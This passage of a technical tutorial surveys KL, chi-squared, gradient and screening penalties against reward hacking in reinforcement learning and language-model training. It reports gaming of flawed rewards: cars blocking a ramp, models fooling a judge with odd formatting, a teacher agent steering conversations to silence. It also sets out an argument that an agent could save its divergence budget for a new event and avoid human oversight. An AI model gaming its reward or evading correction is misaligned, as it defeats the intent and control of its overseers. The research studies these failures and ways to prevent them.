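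If the reference is sound, the variance rises with distance from the demonstrations and the penalty's gradient drops below the critic's. If the variance falls instead, it has collapsed. A flat line at the variance floor is also a bad sign, because the variance may have collapsed if the floor were not there. Where the penalty's gradient is many times larger than the critic's, the agent will follow the clone almost regardless of reward. The plot is worth repeating during online training, as the agent reaches new states.

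If the variance has collapsed, a GP is a good replacement when the state is a short list of measurements and the recordings run to a few thousand steps. A network with a periodic layer is better for images. An engineer who has to keep the existing clone can restrict the penalty to recorded states or shrink α with distance from them. Lowering α everywhere is a poor substitute, because reducing the pull on the verge from 500 to 50 would also reduce the pull on the road from 50 to 5.

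## Using an imitation penalty when the reward is flawed

Besides carrying an expert's skill into online learning, an imitation term can help when the reward is flawed. The reward is often only a proxy for what engineers want, and an agent that optimises it hard enough may score well without doing what they intended. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share a highway with human drivers. Their reward is the average speed of all vehicles, which normally goes with short journeys. The self-driving cars learned to block an on-ramp, which sped up traffic on the highway but left the cars on the ramp stuck indefinitely.

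This is called reward hacking. Human drivers almost never stop indefinitely on a ramp, so a penalty for departing from human driving should discourage that behaviour.

### Cloning and KL penalties in language models

Language-model training follows the same two stages as robot training. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the policy is the model. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to predict answers that people wrote. Zeng, Liu and colleagues point out in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) that SFT is behaviour cloning.

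OpenAI's InstructGPT, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes, is an early example of the full recipe. Its developers cloned human answers using about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict their preferences. Finally, the cloned model practised on 31,000 prompts, with this reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$:

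$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

The second term, averaged over the model's own answers, is a KL penalty towards the clone. The reward model learned mostly from cloned models' answers, so the penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text for which the reward model gives meaningful scores.

InstructGPT's final objective also had a log-likelihood term, similar to DAPG's demonstration term but computed on the model's original pretraining data instead of the demonstrations. The developers added it because RL had lowered scores on public language benchmarks. It made little difference to the contractors' preferences.

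### True reward rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a model moves away from the behaviour-cloned model it started from. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model instead to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. When they optimised a language model against the proxies, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

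With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the clone, the gold score under RL fitted

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $\log d=a/b-1$. The score is back to its starting value at $\log d=a/b$, where the divergence is $e^2\approx7.4$ times its value at the peak. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons there was almost no benefit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the same formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

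In experiments by Gao and colleagues, adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. The gold score depended on how far the model had moved from its starting point, whatever the penalty. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings, but it suggests the penalty mainly limits how far the model moves and doesn't lead to better answers at a given distance.

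The obvious next question is how far to let it go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the problem as choosing among answers whose true rewards have standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, they prove that the expected gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond $K\approx\log(pM)$, extra divergence brings risk without benefit. If $p$ is 0.01, 100,000 comparisons support a divergence of about 7.6, and ten million support about 12.2. A hundred times as much data therefore raises the largest possible gain by only 27%. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in gold reward.

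More preference data therefore justifies a slightly weaker penalty, because it improves the reward. In the theory discussed earlier, more demonstrations of a good expert justify a stronger penalty, because they improve the reference.

### Why some recipes drop the KL term

Developers of recent language models disagree about whether to keep the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards, such as checking the answer to a maths problem, so that the model could move further from its starting point. The Kimi team kept it to stabilise training. DAPO, a prominent RL algorithm from 2025, also has no KL penalty. *ARMOR* (2026), which uses DAPO as its main baseline, calls the penalty the standard defence against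 over-optimisation but notes that too much of it suppresses exploration. For rewards learned from human preferences, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still describes the penalty as typical.

Experiments that remove or weaken the penalty give mixed results. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) found no noticeable effect on training. In *Where to Look* (2026), where a model has to move to a target viewpoint, the fine-tuned model succeeded 24.8% of the time. RL reduced this to 15.0% with a penalty weight of β = 0.05, and to 9.4% with a lower weight of β = 0.01. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO, a common RL algorithm for language models, collapsed without a KL term when rewards were sparse. However, that term kept the model close to the policy that had generated the latest data, which steadied the updates but did not keep the model close to an expert.

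Differences in the reliability of the reward probably explain much of the disagreement. Ackermann and colleagues trained small models on school maths problems. The reward came either from a rule that checked the answer and its format or from a language model judge with 1.5 billion parameters. The table shows test accuracy in percent, with a last column for gradient regularisation, an alternative to the KL penalty described below.

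| Reward and model size | Before RL | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Rule, 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The KL penalty was useless or harmful with the rule, but with the judge it prevented a collapse to 1.9% in the larger model. That figure comes from a single training run. The smaller model's answers contained superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags, which led the judge to overrate them.

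### A correlation that breaks under optimisation

Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking in a way that explains why staying close to a reference policy might help. Designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true reward in the behaviour they have in mind. The definition therefore assumes that the proxy $\tilde R$ and the true reward $R$ have a correlation $r>0$ over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the reference policy.

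The delivery robot fits this definition. Suppose each collision lowers the true reward by 20, but the proxy leaves this out. The short cut is then worth 4 on average instead of 10, while the detour is still worth 8 and waiting 0. On the smoothed clone's trips, the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of 0.13, which is positive only because waiting is bad by both measures. An agent that maximises the proxy takes the short cut every time and earns an average true reward of 4, compared with 6.26 for the clone.

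To bound the damage, Laidlaw and colleagues compare occupancy measures. The occupancy measure $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted share of time that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. The chi-squared divergence between the agent's occupancy and the reference's is

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_0)=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\big(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_0(s,a)\big)^2}{\mu_0(s,a)}$$

Let $\tilde Z$ and $Z$ be the proxy and the true reward, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference. The part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain is $\tilde Z-rZ$, and its variance under the reference is $1-r^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the occupancy can raise the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Applying this to the unexplained part and rearranging gives

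$$\Delta_{\text{true}}\ \ge\ \frac1r\Big(\Delta_{\text{proxy}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

where each $\Delta$ is the agent's gain over the reference in standard deviations. For example, suppose $r=0.8$ and the proxy has risen by 2. If $\chi^2=9$, the true reward has risen by at least 0.25. If $\chi^2=16$, the bound allows a fall of 0.5.

The bound suggests maximising the proxy minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\lambda$ is the proxy's standard deviation times $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. A proxy that tracks the true reward well needs a weaker penalty. For the delivery robot, the formula gives $\lambda\approx2.0$.

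| Objective | Short-cut probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 0.35 | 8.35 | 6.26 |
| Proxy alone | 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Proxy with KL penalty, α = 2 | 0.61 | 9.21 | 5.56 |
| Proxy with KL penalty, best strength (α ≈ 30) | 0.37 | 8.47 | 6.27 |
| Proxy with χ² penalty, λ ≈ 2.0 | 0.42 | 8.83 | 6.33 |

The KL penalty at α = 2 doesn't prevent reward hacking. The χ² penalty does slightly better than the best KL penalty because it lets the robot drop its useless waits completely before it takes many more short cuts. Both gains are tiny compared with the 8 that the detour would earn, since the proxy doesn't favour the detour over the short cut.

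### Penalising where the agent goes

Action choices and occupancy are equivalent in a one-step task but can differ widely in longer tasks. Laidlaw and colleagues use a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, because all the tomatoes look watered from there. Suppose the robot has 100 steps and one chance to enter the sprinkler, and stays there if it enters. The reference policy enters with probability 1%, and the agent with probability 50%.

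| When the chance comes | KL between action choices | Share of time in the sprinkler | χ² between occupancies |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 1.61 | from 1% to 50% | 24 |
| Last step | 1.61 | from 0.01% to 0.5% | 0.24 |

The KL penalty on actions is the same in both cases, although the early choice wastes the whole episode and the late one wastes a single step. The χ² penalty on occupancy is a hundred times larger for the early choice.

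Chi-squared also reacts more strongly than the KL divergence to behaviour that is rare under the reference. If the reference entered the sprinkler at the first step only once in 10,000 episodes, the KL divergence would rise from 1.6 to 3.9, but $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ would rise from about 5 to 50.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty from a broad family of divergences between action choices is guaranteed to prevent reward hacking. For every such penalty, they construct a problem in which a policy scores better than the reference policy on the penalised objective but worse on the true reward.

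An agent cannot calculate its occupancy directly in a large task, so their algorithm, ORPO, estimates the penalty with a GAIL-style classifier. They tested it on five tasks: driving, watering tomatoes, setting lockdown rules in a simulated pandemic (where the proxy omitted political costs), giving insulin to simulated diabetes patients (where the proxy put the price of insulin first) and answering prompts. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs.

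| Task | Reference | Proxy alone | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

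The insulin task shows the difference most clearly. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the reference in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Nearly all of the improvement there came from penalising occupancy rather than from using χ², since a KL penalty on occupancy also reached −48.9. On the tomato task, using χ² mattered too, since KL on occupancy reached only 6.86. For the language model, which gives one answer per prompt, the action and occupancy penalties are the same, and the advantage of χ² over KL is smaller than the variation between runs.

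These figures use the best strength for each method, and finding it requires the true reward, which an engineer with a flawed proxy doesn't have. The theoretical strength depends on $r$, so computing it also requires the true reward. An engineer could estimate $r$ by having people score a sample of the reference policy's behaviour. The method also needs a trusted reference policy, since the bound only guarantees doing no worse than the reference.

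### Gradient regularisation

A penalty towards a reference also blocks improvements that the reference never tried. Ackermann and colleagues avoid this by looking at the shape of the reward around the current policy. They argue that exploits often sit on narrow peaks: an answer with a particular odd format fools the judge, while a slightly different one doesn't. Broad peaks are more likely to reflect something real. Near a narrow peak, the gradient tends to be large, so they penalise its size:

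$$\max_\phi\ J(\phi)-\gamma\,\|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\|^2$$

where $\phi$ stands for the model's parameters and $J$ is its expected proxy reward. To estimate the effect of the penalty, the algorithm computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, computes the gradient again and compares the two. On one maths task, this lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly mattered because generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

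In the maths experiments above, gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty in all four settings. It also beat the KL penalty on general instruction following, with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge. A 3-billion-parameter model beat the reference answers 26% of the time after fine-tuning, 44% after RL without a penalty, 53% with a KL penalty and 59% with gradient regularisation.

Gradient regularisation needs no trusted reference policy, but it assumes that errors in the reward are sharp. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that it may favour a broad region where the proxy is wrong. The delivery robot's reward has this kind of error because it overvalues every short cut by the same amount. The method would therefore offer no protection. Their theory also assumes continuous actions, which language models don't have.

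### Penalising only the suspicious samples

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) keeps the KL penalty but applies it to only about 10% of samples. The paper trains image generators, where reward hacking can produce noisy, blurred pictures that still score well. To find images whose proxy reward may be too high, GARDO compares the proxy with two other reward models. Suppose an image beats 95% of its batch on the proxy, but only 40% and 30% on the other two, an average of 35%. Its uncertainty score is $0.95-0.35=0.60$. Only the images with the highest uncertainty scores receive the penalty, so it doesn't limit improvement on the rest.

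GARDO also replaces the reference with the current policy when the divergence passes a threshold or after a set number of updates. It gives extra weight to good images that differ from the others in their group. The table compares GARDO with ordinary RL on two proxies, the legibility of text in the image and the correct arrangement of objects. HPSv3 is a model of human preferences that was not used in training. The original generator scored 0.58 on text, 0.63 on arrangement and 9.70 on HPSv3.

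| Proxy | Method | Proxy score | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 |
| Text | KL on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 |
| Text | GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 |
| Arrangement | No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| Arrangement | KL on every image | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| Arrangement | GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 |

GARDO matched the proxy scores of unpenalised training while losing much less quality. On the arrangement task, however, its HPSv3 score still fell below the original generator's, whereas the uniform KL penalty raised the score. GARDO also allowed more new behaviour. A generator trained with it on pictures of one to nine objects drew ten correctly 38% of the time, compared with 9% under a uniform penalty of the same strength and 1% for the original generator.

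Because GARDO keeps updating its reference policy, it relies less on a trusted policy than on its extra reward models. If all three reward models make the same mistake, their scores agree and GARDO does not penalise the image. He and colleagues also report gains on two quality measures, Aesthetic and ImageReward, but GARDO uses these same models to select the images it penalises, so HPSv3 is better evidence.

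### Screening experience instead of restraining the policy

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, question whether any single penalty strength can do the job. In their tests, the reference is a policy trained in a safe version of a task, where the exploit is impossible. They then compare it with an "oracle" trained on the true reward and with a policy that exploits the proxy. A useful strength must rank the oracle above both. Let $J$ be a policy's proxy reward and $D$ its divergence from the reference, with subscripts $O$, $H$ and $F$ for the oracle, the exploiting policy and the reference. If the exploiting policy is further from the reference than the oracle is, the strength must satisfy

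$$\frac{J_H-J_O}{D_H-D_O}<\lambda<\frac{J_O-J_F}{D_O}$$

Suppose the proxy rewards are 10 for the reference, 14 for the oracle and 30 for the exploiting policy, and the divergences are 2 for the oracle and 4 for the exploiting policy. Then $\lambda$ has to be both above 8 and below 2, which is impossible.

Opryshko and colleagues checked this in four grid worlds, with ten training runs in each, using penalties on occupancy. They made the policies random either with a softmax over the action values or by taking the best action except for an occasional random one (ε-greedy). The table shows the percentage of runs in which a suitable penalty strength existed.

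| Task | χ², softmax | KL, softmax | χ², ε-greedy | KL, ε-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a box | 0 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Punishment only when supervised | 100 | 100 | 40 | 50 |
| Watering tomatoes | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Collecting diamonds, not rocks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The test ranks existing policies and doesn't train any under the penalty. Training might find a compromise that beats all three, and Laidlaw and colleagues got good results on a similar tomato task with a different reference policy. Even so, the table shows that a penalty strong enough to block a high-reward exploit can easily also block the improvement the designer wants, especially when the reference policy is far from the best one.

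Modification-considering value learning (MCVL) screens the experience that the agent learns from instead of restraining its policy. When a step brings an unexpected reward, MCVL makes two temporary copies of the agent and trains one with that step and one without it. It then scores both policies with the agent's current reward model and critic. If learning from the step leads to a lower score, MCVL discards the step.

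In the box task, the agent should push a box upwards, but a faulty cell gives 5 points each time the agent steps on it. The copy that learns about the cell starts to neglect the box, and the existing reward model gives that behaviour a low score. If the scores are within $\varepsilon$ of the true returns, MCVL never accepts a step if including it would lower the forecast policy's true return by more than $2\varepsilon$, and never rejects one that would raise it by more than $2\varepsilon$.

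Across the four grid worlds and three simulated robots, MCVL performed about as well as the oracle, while ordinary RL exploited the proxy. On the robots, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. But much of the benefit may come from the early reward model. Freezing that model and training on its predictions matched the oracle on five of the seven tasks, but failed badly where the model contained errors.

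MCVL doesn't require a trusted policy, but its starting data must be free of exploits. For the robots, random movements were enough because they almost never triggered the exploit. For the grid worlds, the researchers had to build safe versions of the environments. Most tests also used the environment's true dynamics to score the copies. On the tomato task, MCVL worked only with a model that tracked which tomatoes were really wet.

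The screening also fails if the early reward model already gives the exploit a high reward. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to circle and collect boosts instead of finishing the race. If the reward model had learned from the starting data to reward collecting boosts, MCVL would accept the circling.

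## What closeness to a cloned policy cannot rule out

A KL penalty usually measures how far the agent is from a clone of the expert, not from the expert. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) argues that this substitution can fail even when the clone is nearly ideal. A well-calibrated clone gives some small probability to behaviour that the expert would never show, because the recordings can't rule it out. An agent with a flawed reward can then build its whole policy around that behaviour.

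Here the clone's predictions are rightly uncertain about what the expert would do, so the penalty becomes too weak. Variance collapse causes the opposite problem, making the penalty too strong when a Gaussian clone is used in unfamiliar states.

### Near the clone, infinitely far from the expert

Two towns that are each 10 kilometres from a third can't be more than 20 kilometres apart. This rule, the triangle inequality, holds for ordinary distances but not for the KL divergence.

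Suppose the expert's choice is a coin that always lands tails, and heads would be a disaster. After 98 recorded tails, a clone with the same smoothing as the delivery robot's gives heads a probability of 1%. An agent that earns slightly more reward for heads raises this to 2%. The three divergences are

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{expert}\,\|\,\text{clone})=\ln\frac{1}{0.99}\approx0.010$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{agent}\,\|\,\text{clone})=0.02\ln\frac{0.02}{0.01}+0.98\ln\frac{0.98}{0.99}\approx0.004$$

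$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{agent}\,\|\,\text{expert})=\infty$$

The expert and the agent are both very close to the clone, yet the agent sometimes gives heads, which the expert never does. More demonstrations shrink the KL divergences of the expert and the agent from the clone, but KL(agent‖expert) stays infinite as long as the agent gives heads any probability.

If the clone gives an action probability $p$, a policy that always takes that action has a KL divergence of $\ln(1/p)$ from the clone. The delivery robot's smoothed clone waits on one trip in 23, although the expert never waits. If a sensor fault produced rewards for waiting, the agent could wait on every trip with a divergence of only $\ln 23\approx3.1$. A penalty based on the expert's own probabilities would be infinite if the agent ever waited.

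### What a Bayesian imitator leaves open

Smoothing is a crude way to express doubt. A Bayesian imitator does it more carefully, by keeping a list of models of the demonstrator, each with a weight. After every recorded action, it raises the weights of the models that predicted the action well and lowers the others. Its own prediction is the weighted average

$$\xi(a\mid h)=\sum_{\nu}w(\nu\mid h)\,\nu(a\mid h)$$

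where $h$ is the history so far, $\nu$ is one of the models and $w(\nu\mid h)$ is its current weight.

Cohen and colleagues study an extreme version called Solomonoff induction, in which the list contains every computer program that could describe the demonstrator. A program of $\ell$ bits starts with weight $2^{-\ell}$. This method would take unlimited computation, so nobody can run it, but theorists use it as a model of ideal learning from data.

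The average is an excellent clone by the usual standard. It gives every sequence of actions at least $w(\mu)$ times the probability that the true model $\mu$ gives it, where $w(\mu)$ is the starting weight of that model. The total divergence from expert to clone is therefore at most $\ln(1/w(\mu))$, however long the recordings are. If the shortest exact description of the expert takes 1,000 bits, the total is at most 693 nats (the unit for divergences with natural logarithms). Over a billion steps, that averages less than a millionth of a nat per step.

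### Why a new situation weakens the penalty

The main theorem concerns what happens after an event $E$ that has never occurred before. Let $K(E)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event, and $K(U)$ the length of the shortest program that computes the reward. For any value $v$ below the highest expected reward that the agent could reach by its own estimate, there is a policy that earns more than $v$ and satisfies, in bits,

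$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi)\le K(E)+K(U)+K(v')+d$$

Here $v'$ is the target $v$ multiplied by the probability of the history so far, and $d$ is a constant that depends on the programming language. The proof constructs rival models of the demonstrator:

1. Take any program $s$ in the imitator's list.
2. Write a new program $s'$ that predicts exactly as $s$ does until $E$ happens. From then on, it predicts that the demonstrator will maximise the reward $U$ up to the target.
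3. The new program needs code to recognise $E$, compute $U$ and store the target. It is therefore longer than $s$ by at most the number of bits on the right-hand side of the bound, which we can call $B$. Its starting weight is at least $2^{-B}$ times that of $s$.
4. Until $E$ happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no recording can favour one over the other. The ratio of their weights stays the same.
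5. Adding up over all the programs, the altered ones hold at least $2^{-B}$ of the total weight when $E$ occurs. The clone therefore gives any course of action at least $2^{-B}$ times the probability that a reward-maximiser gives it, and the divergence is at most $B$ bits.

The bound doesn't depend on how harmful the behaviour is or how long it continues. If $B$ is 100 bits (about 69 nats), an agent that pursues the flawed reward for a million steps diverges from the clone by an average of less than 0.0001 nats per step.

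If its task isn't urgent, the agent can wait for a new situation. The divergence over a whole episode is the divergence up to some moment plus the expected divergence afterwards, so the agent can copy the clone exactly, adding no divergence, and save its whole allowance for the first unprecedented event. Since people can correct a badly behaved agent, avoiding human oversight can be one way to collect more of a flawed reward, and the penalty would not reliably prevent it.

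### More data, and a different distance

More recordings would help if they came to include all the simple events, leaving only complicated ones unprecedented. Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly. As the length $t$ of the history grows, the description length of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including $\log\log\log t$.

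The proof uses the time step itself as the unprecedented event. "It is now step $T$" is never true before step $T$, and some enormous values of $T$ have very short descriptions. A trillion is easier to describe than most ten-digit numbers, and there is always a larger number that is easy to describe. But the proposition doesn't guarantee that such an event will come soon. An agent that runs for a year may never reach one of these steps, so the urgency of the problem depends on how often new events that are easy to describe occur in ordinary life.

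Replacing the KL divergence with a measure that obeys the triangle inequality might look like a solution. Total variation distance is such a measure:

$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\pi')=\frac12\sum_a\big|\pi(a)-\pi'(a)\big|$$

A limit on total variation distance is a worse safeguard than a limit on KL divergence, even when the reference is the expert itself. Moving a tenth of the probability to a new action adds 0.1 to the distance, whether the expert takes that action often or never. The agent therefore does best by moving as much probability as the limit allows to whichever action has the highest reward. Cohen and colleagues prove that only actions that are optimal for the flawed reward become more likely than under the reference.

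Suppose the delivery robot has a perfect clone of the expert and finds a road that gives a reward of 12 but crosses a railway line. It takes the new road on one trip in ten under a total variation limit of 0.1, and never under a KL penalty. The KL divergence is the better choice when the reference is trustworthy, but it has a weakness when the reference is only a guess about the expert.

### A teacher that stops talking

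Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real language model. The clone was the base version of Mixtral, which had been trained to predict text. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's replies. After each reply, a separate model, DistilBERT, scored how positive the student sounded on a scale from 0 to 1, and the teacher received this score as its reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

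They first tried the usual fixed penalty per token, but couldn't find a strength that worked. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer constrained it, and when the penalty was large enough to prevent this, the agent didn't learn at all. They therefore built a network whose total divergence per episode could not exceed a set budget, and raised this budget gradually during training. They trained three agents with a final budget of 20 nats and four with a final budget of 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

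The agents learned to say almost nothing. An empty message from the teacher tended to produce an empty reply, which DistilBERT scored as neutral, at 0.5. Short exchanges also left room for more replies, and so for more rewards. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher switched from double to single line spacing to fit more replies in. A budget of 10 nats was too small for that change, or for making sure that the student stayed silent too, but the teacher still used nearly all of it to move the conversation towards silence.

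GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the first of each pair, with 95% confidence intervals of ±2 to ±5 percentage points.

| Comparison | First judged better | First judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Budget of 20 against Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| Budget of 10 against Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| Budget of 20 against budget of 10 | 17.7% | 14.3% |

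A budget of 10 nats allows the agent to do in every conversation something that the clone would do in only about one in 22,000 ($e^{10}\approx22{,}026$). Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who writes things like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of the clone but further than that from the people whose writing the clone had learned to predict. Their view is plausible, but it is a guess, because they did not search the training text.

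### Total divergence and divergence per step

The teacher used most of its KL budget in the first few messages. Once a conversation contains several empty messages, Mixtral assigns a high probability to more of them, so staying silent adds almost no further KL divergence. In general, a clone that conditions on the history will come to predict whatever pattern the agent has started.

Engineers often report the average divergence per token, which hides this kind of change. Cohen and colleagues retrained the agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the permitted average per token. But the share of empty messages stayed about the same with the 10-nat budget and rose with the 20-nat budget, because more of each conversation came after the switch.

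The same arithmetic applies to a penalty with a fixed strength $\alpha$. Suppose that switching to a bad strategy costs $C$ nats once and then brings $g$ more reward at every step. Over $T$ steps, the switch pays if

$$gT>\alpha C$$

With $\alpha=2$, $C=10$ and $g=0.1$, the extra reward from switching exceeds the penalty in any episode longer than 200 steps. An engineer who tuned the penalty strength on 100-step episodes would see no sign of the problem. It therefore helps to measure the divergence over whole episodes, at the longest length the agent will face, and to plot how it accumulates. A sharp rise followed by a flat line suggests that the agent has switched to a pattern the clone then continues.

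The chi-squared penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues use would be larger for behaviour this rare, but it also compares the agent with the clone rather than with the expert. In the coin example, the chi-squared divergence from agent to clone is only 0.01.

### How far the argument reaches

The theorem shows that there is a harmful policy with a small KL divergence from an ideal imitator, but not that training would find it. Today's systems are far from ideal in both imitation and planning, and Cohen and colleagues accept that current models are too weak to show the predicted failure precisely.

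The size of the bound is also uncertain. It includes the length of the reward function, and a reward model with millions of parameters may have no description shorter than millions of bits. We can't conclude anything from a bound that large about an agent with a budget of 20 nats. The argument is strongest when the reward is simple, such as a counter or a score on a screen, or when some simple behaviour happens to earn a high reward.

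The experiment is an example of the second case. Silence required little divergence from the clone because it is a simple pattern, and it would have required equally little under any other reward. The experiment confirmed that an agent can use a small divergence to turn a clone towards simple behaviour that few people would show. Cohen and colleagues think this helps to explain the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. They say they did not confirm another step of the argument, that reward-maximising policies are simple because a short program can specify them. With six agents, one reward and one clone, the experiment can't show how common the effect is.

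The paper's abstract also states that all leading language models have a KL penalty towards a purely predictive model. That is too broad, since some developers have dropped the penalty. Dropping it removes a weak restriction without adding a better one.

### Does reward extrapolate better than behaviour?

In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that staying close to human behaviour works only until people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves, and that designers then need a more direct definition of good and bad outcomes. Another replied that rewards have the same difficulty, arguing that if past rewards are a good guide to what to reward in a new situation, then past behaviour is probably a good guide to what counts as normal there. This second commenter added that normal behaviour isn't always safe.

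The first commenter answered that people can judge results in situations where they couldn't have chosen the actions. They can reward an AI for winning at chess, arriving safely or curing malaria, even if its steps make no sense as human actions. On this view, AI systems could achieve ordinary goals in many ways that people wouldn't.

This seems right for chess, where the rules determine who has won. It is less convincing for the cases that worry Cohen and colleagues, where the recorded result is unreliable. A record that malaria has disappeared could mean that nobody has the disease or that the agent has interfered with the reporting, and it is harder to tell which when the agent's steps are unfamiliar.

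The objection does identify a real drawback, though. Suppose a chess player finds the best move 30% of the time. An agent that always plays it diverges from a perfect clone of that player by $\ln(1/0.3)\approx1.2$ nats per move, or 48 nats over 40 moves. If total divergence were limited to 10 nats, the agent could reliably play the best move only about eight times. Consistently skilled play can therefore require more divergence than a single switch to a simple exploit, unless the clone assigns higher probability to strong moves as the game goes on. Cohen and colleagues concede that such a restriction may limit what a very capable agent can achieve. They aim for performance somewhat above the human level without catastrophes.

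Another reader compared the result to adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that fool a classifier, and suggested applying the penalty at several scales. For example, a conversation in which the teacher says nothing may look acceptable token by token but odd in a one-line summary. The reader wasn't sure that odd conversations would always have improbable summaries, and said somebody would need to test this.

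### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose changing the clone. They take the idea from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), whose imitator underestimates the probability of every action and, with the remaining probability, asks the demonstrator what to do.

The imitator ranks its models by weight. It keeps a model if the model's weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. (This $\alpha$ is a threshold, unrelated to the strength of a penalty.) For each action, it then uses the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives:

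$$\nu_\alpha(a\mid h)=\min_{\nu\in\text{top set}}\nu(a\mid h)$$

The table shows an invented example for the delivery robot with $\alpha=0.2$. Model A is the true expert. Model C, which predicts that the expert will start to wait on every trip, has a tenth of the total weight and falls below the threshold.

| Action | Model A, weight 0.6 | Model B, weight 0.3 | Model C, weight 0.1 | Bayesian average | Cautious imitator |
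|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short cut | 0.333 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.275 | 0.25 |
| Detour | 0.667 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.667 |
| Wait | 0 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.115 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | – | 0.083 |

The Bayesian average waits on more than one trip in ten, but the cautious imitator never waits, because one of the models it treats as plausible gives waiting zero probability.

As long as the true expert is among the remaining models, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the expert does. A lower probability in the denominator makes the KL divergence larger, so

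$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{agent}\,\|\,\nu_\alpha)\ge\mathrm{KL}(\text{agent}\,\|\,\text{expert})$$

Limiting the agent's divergence from this imitator therefore also limits its divergence from the expert, which the ordinary clone could not guarantee. If the expert would never do something, the agent can't do it under any finite limit. Cohen and colleagues describe this as a change from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do".

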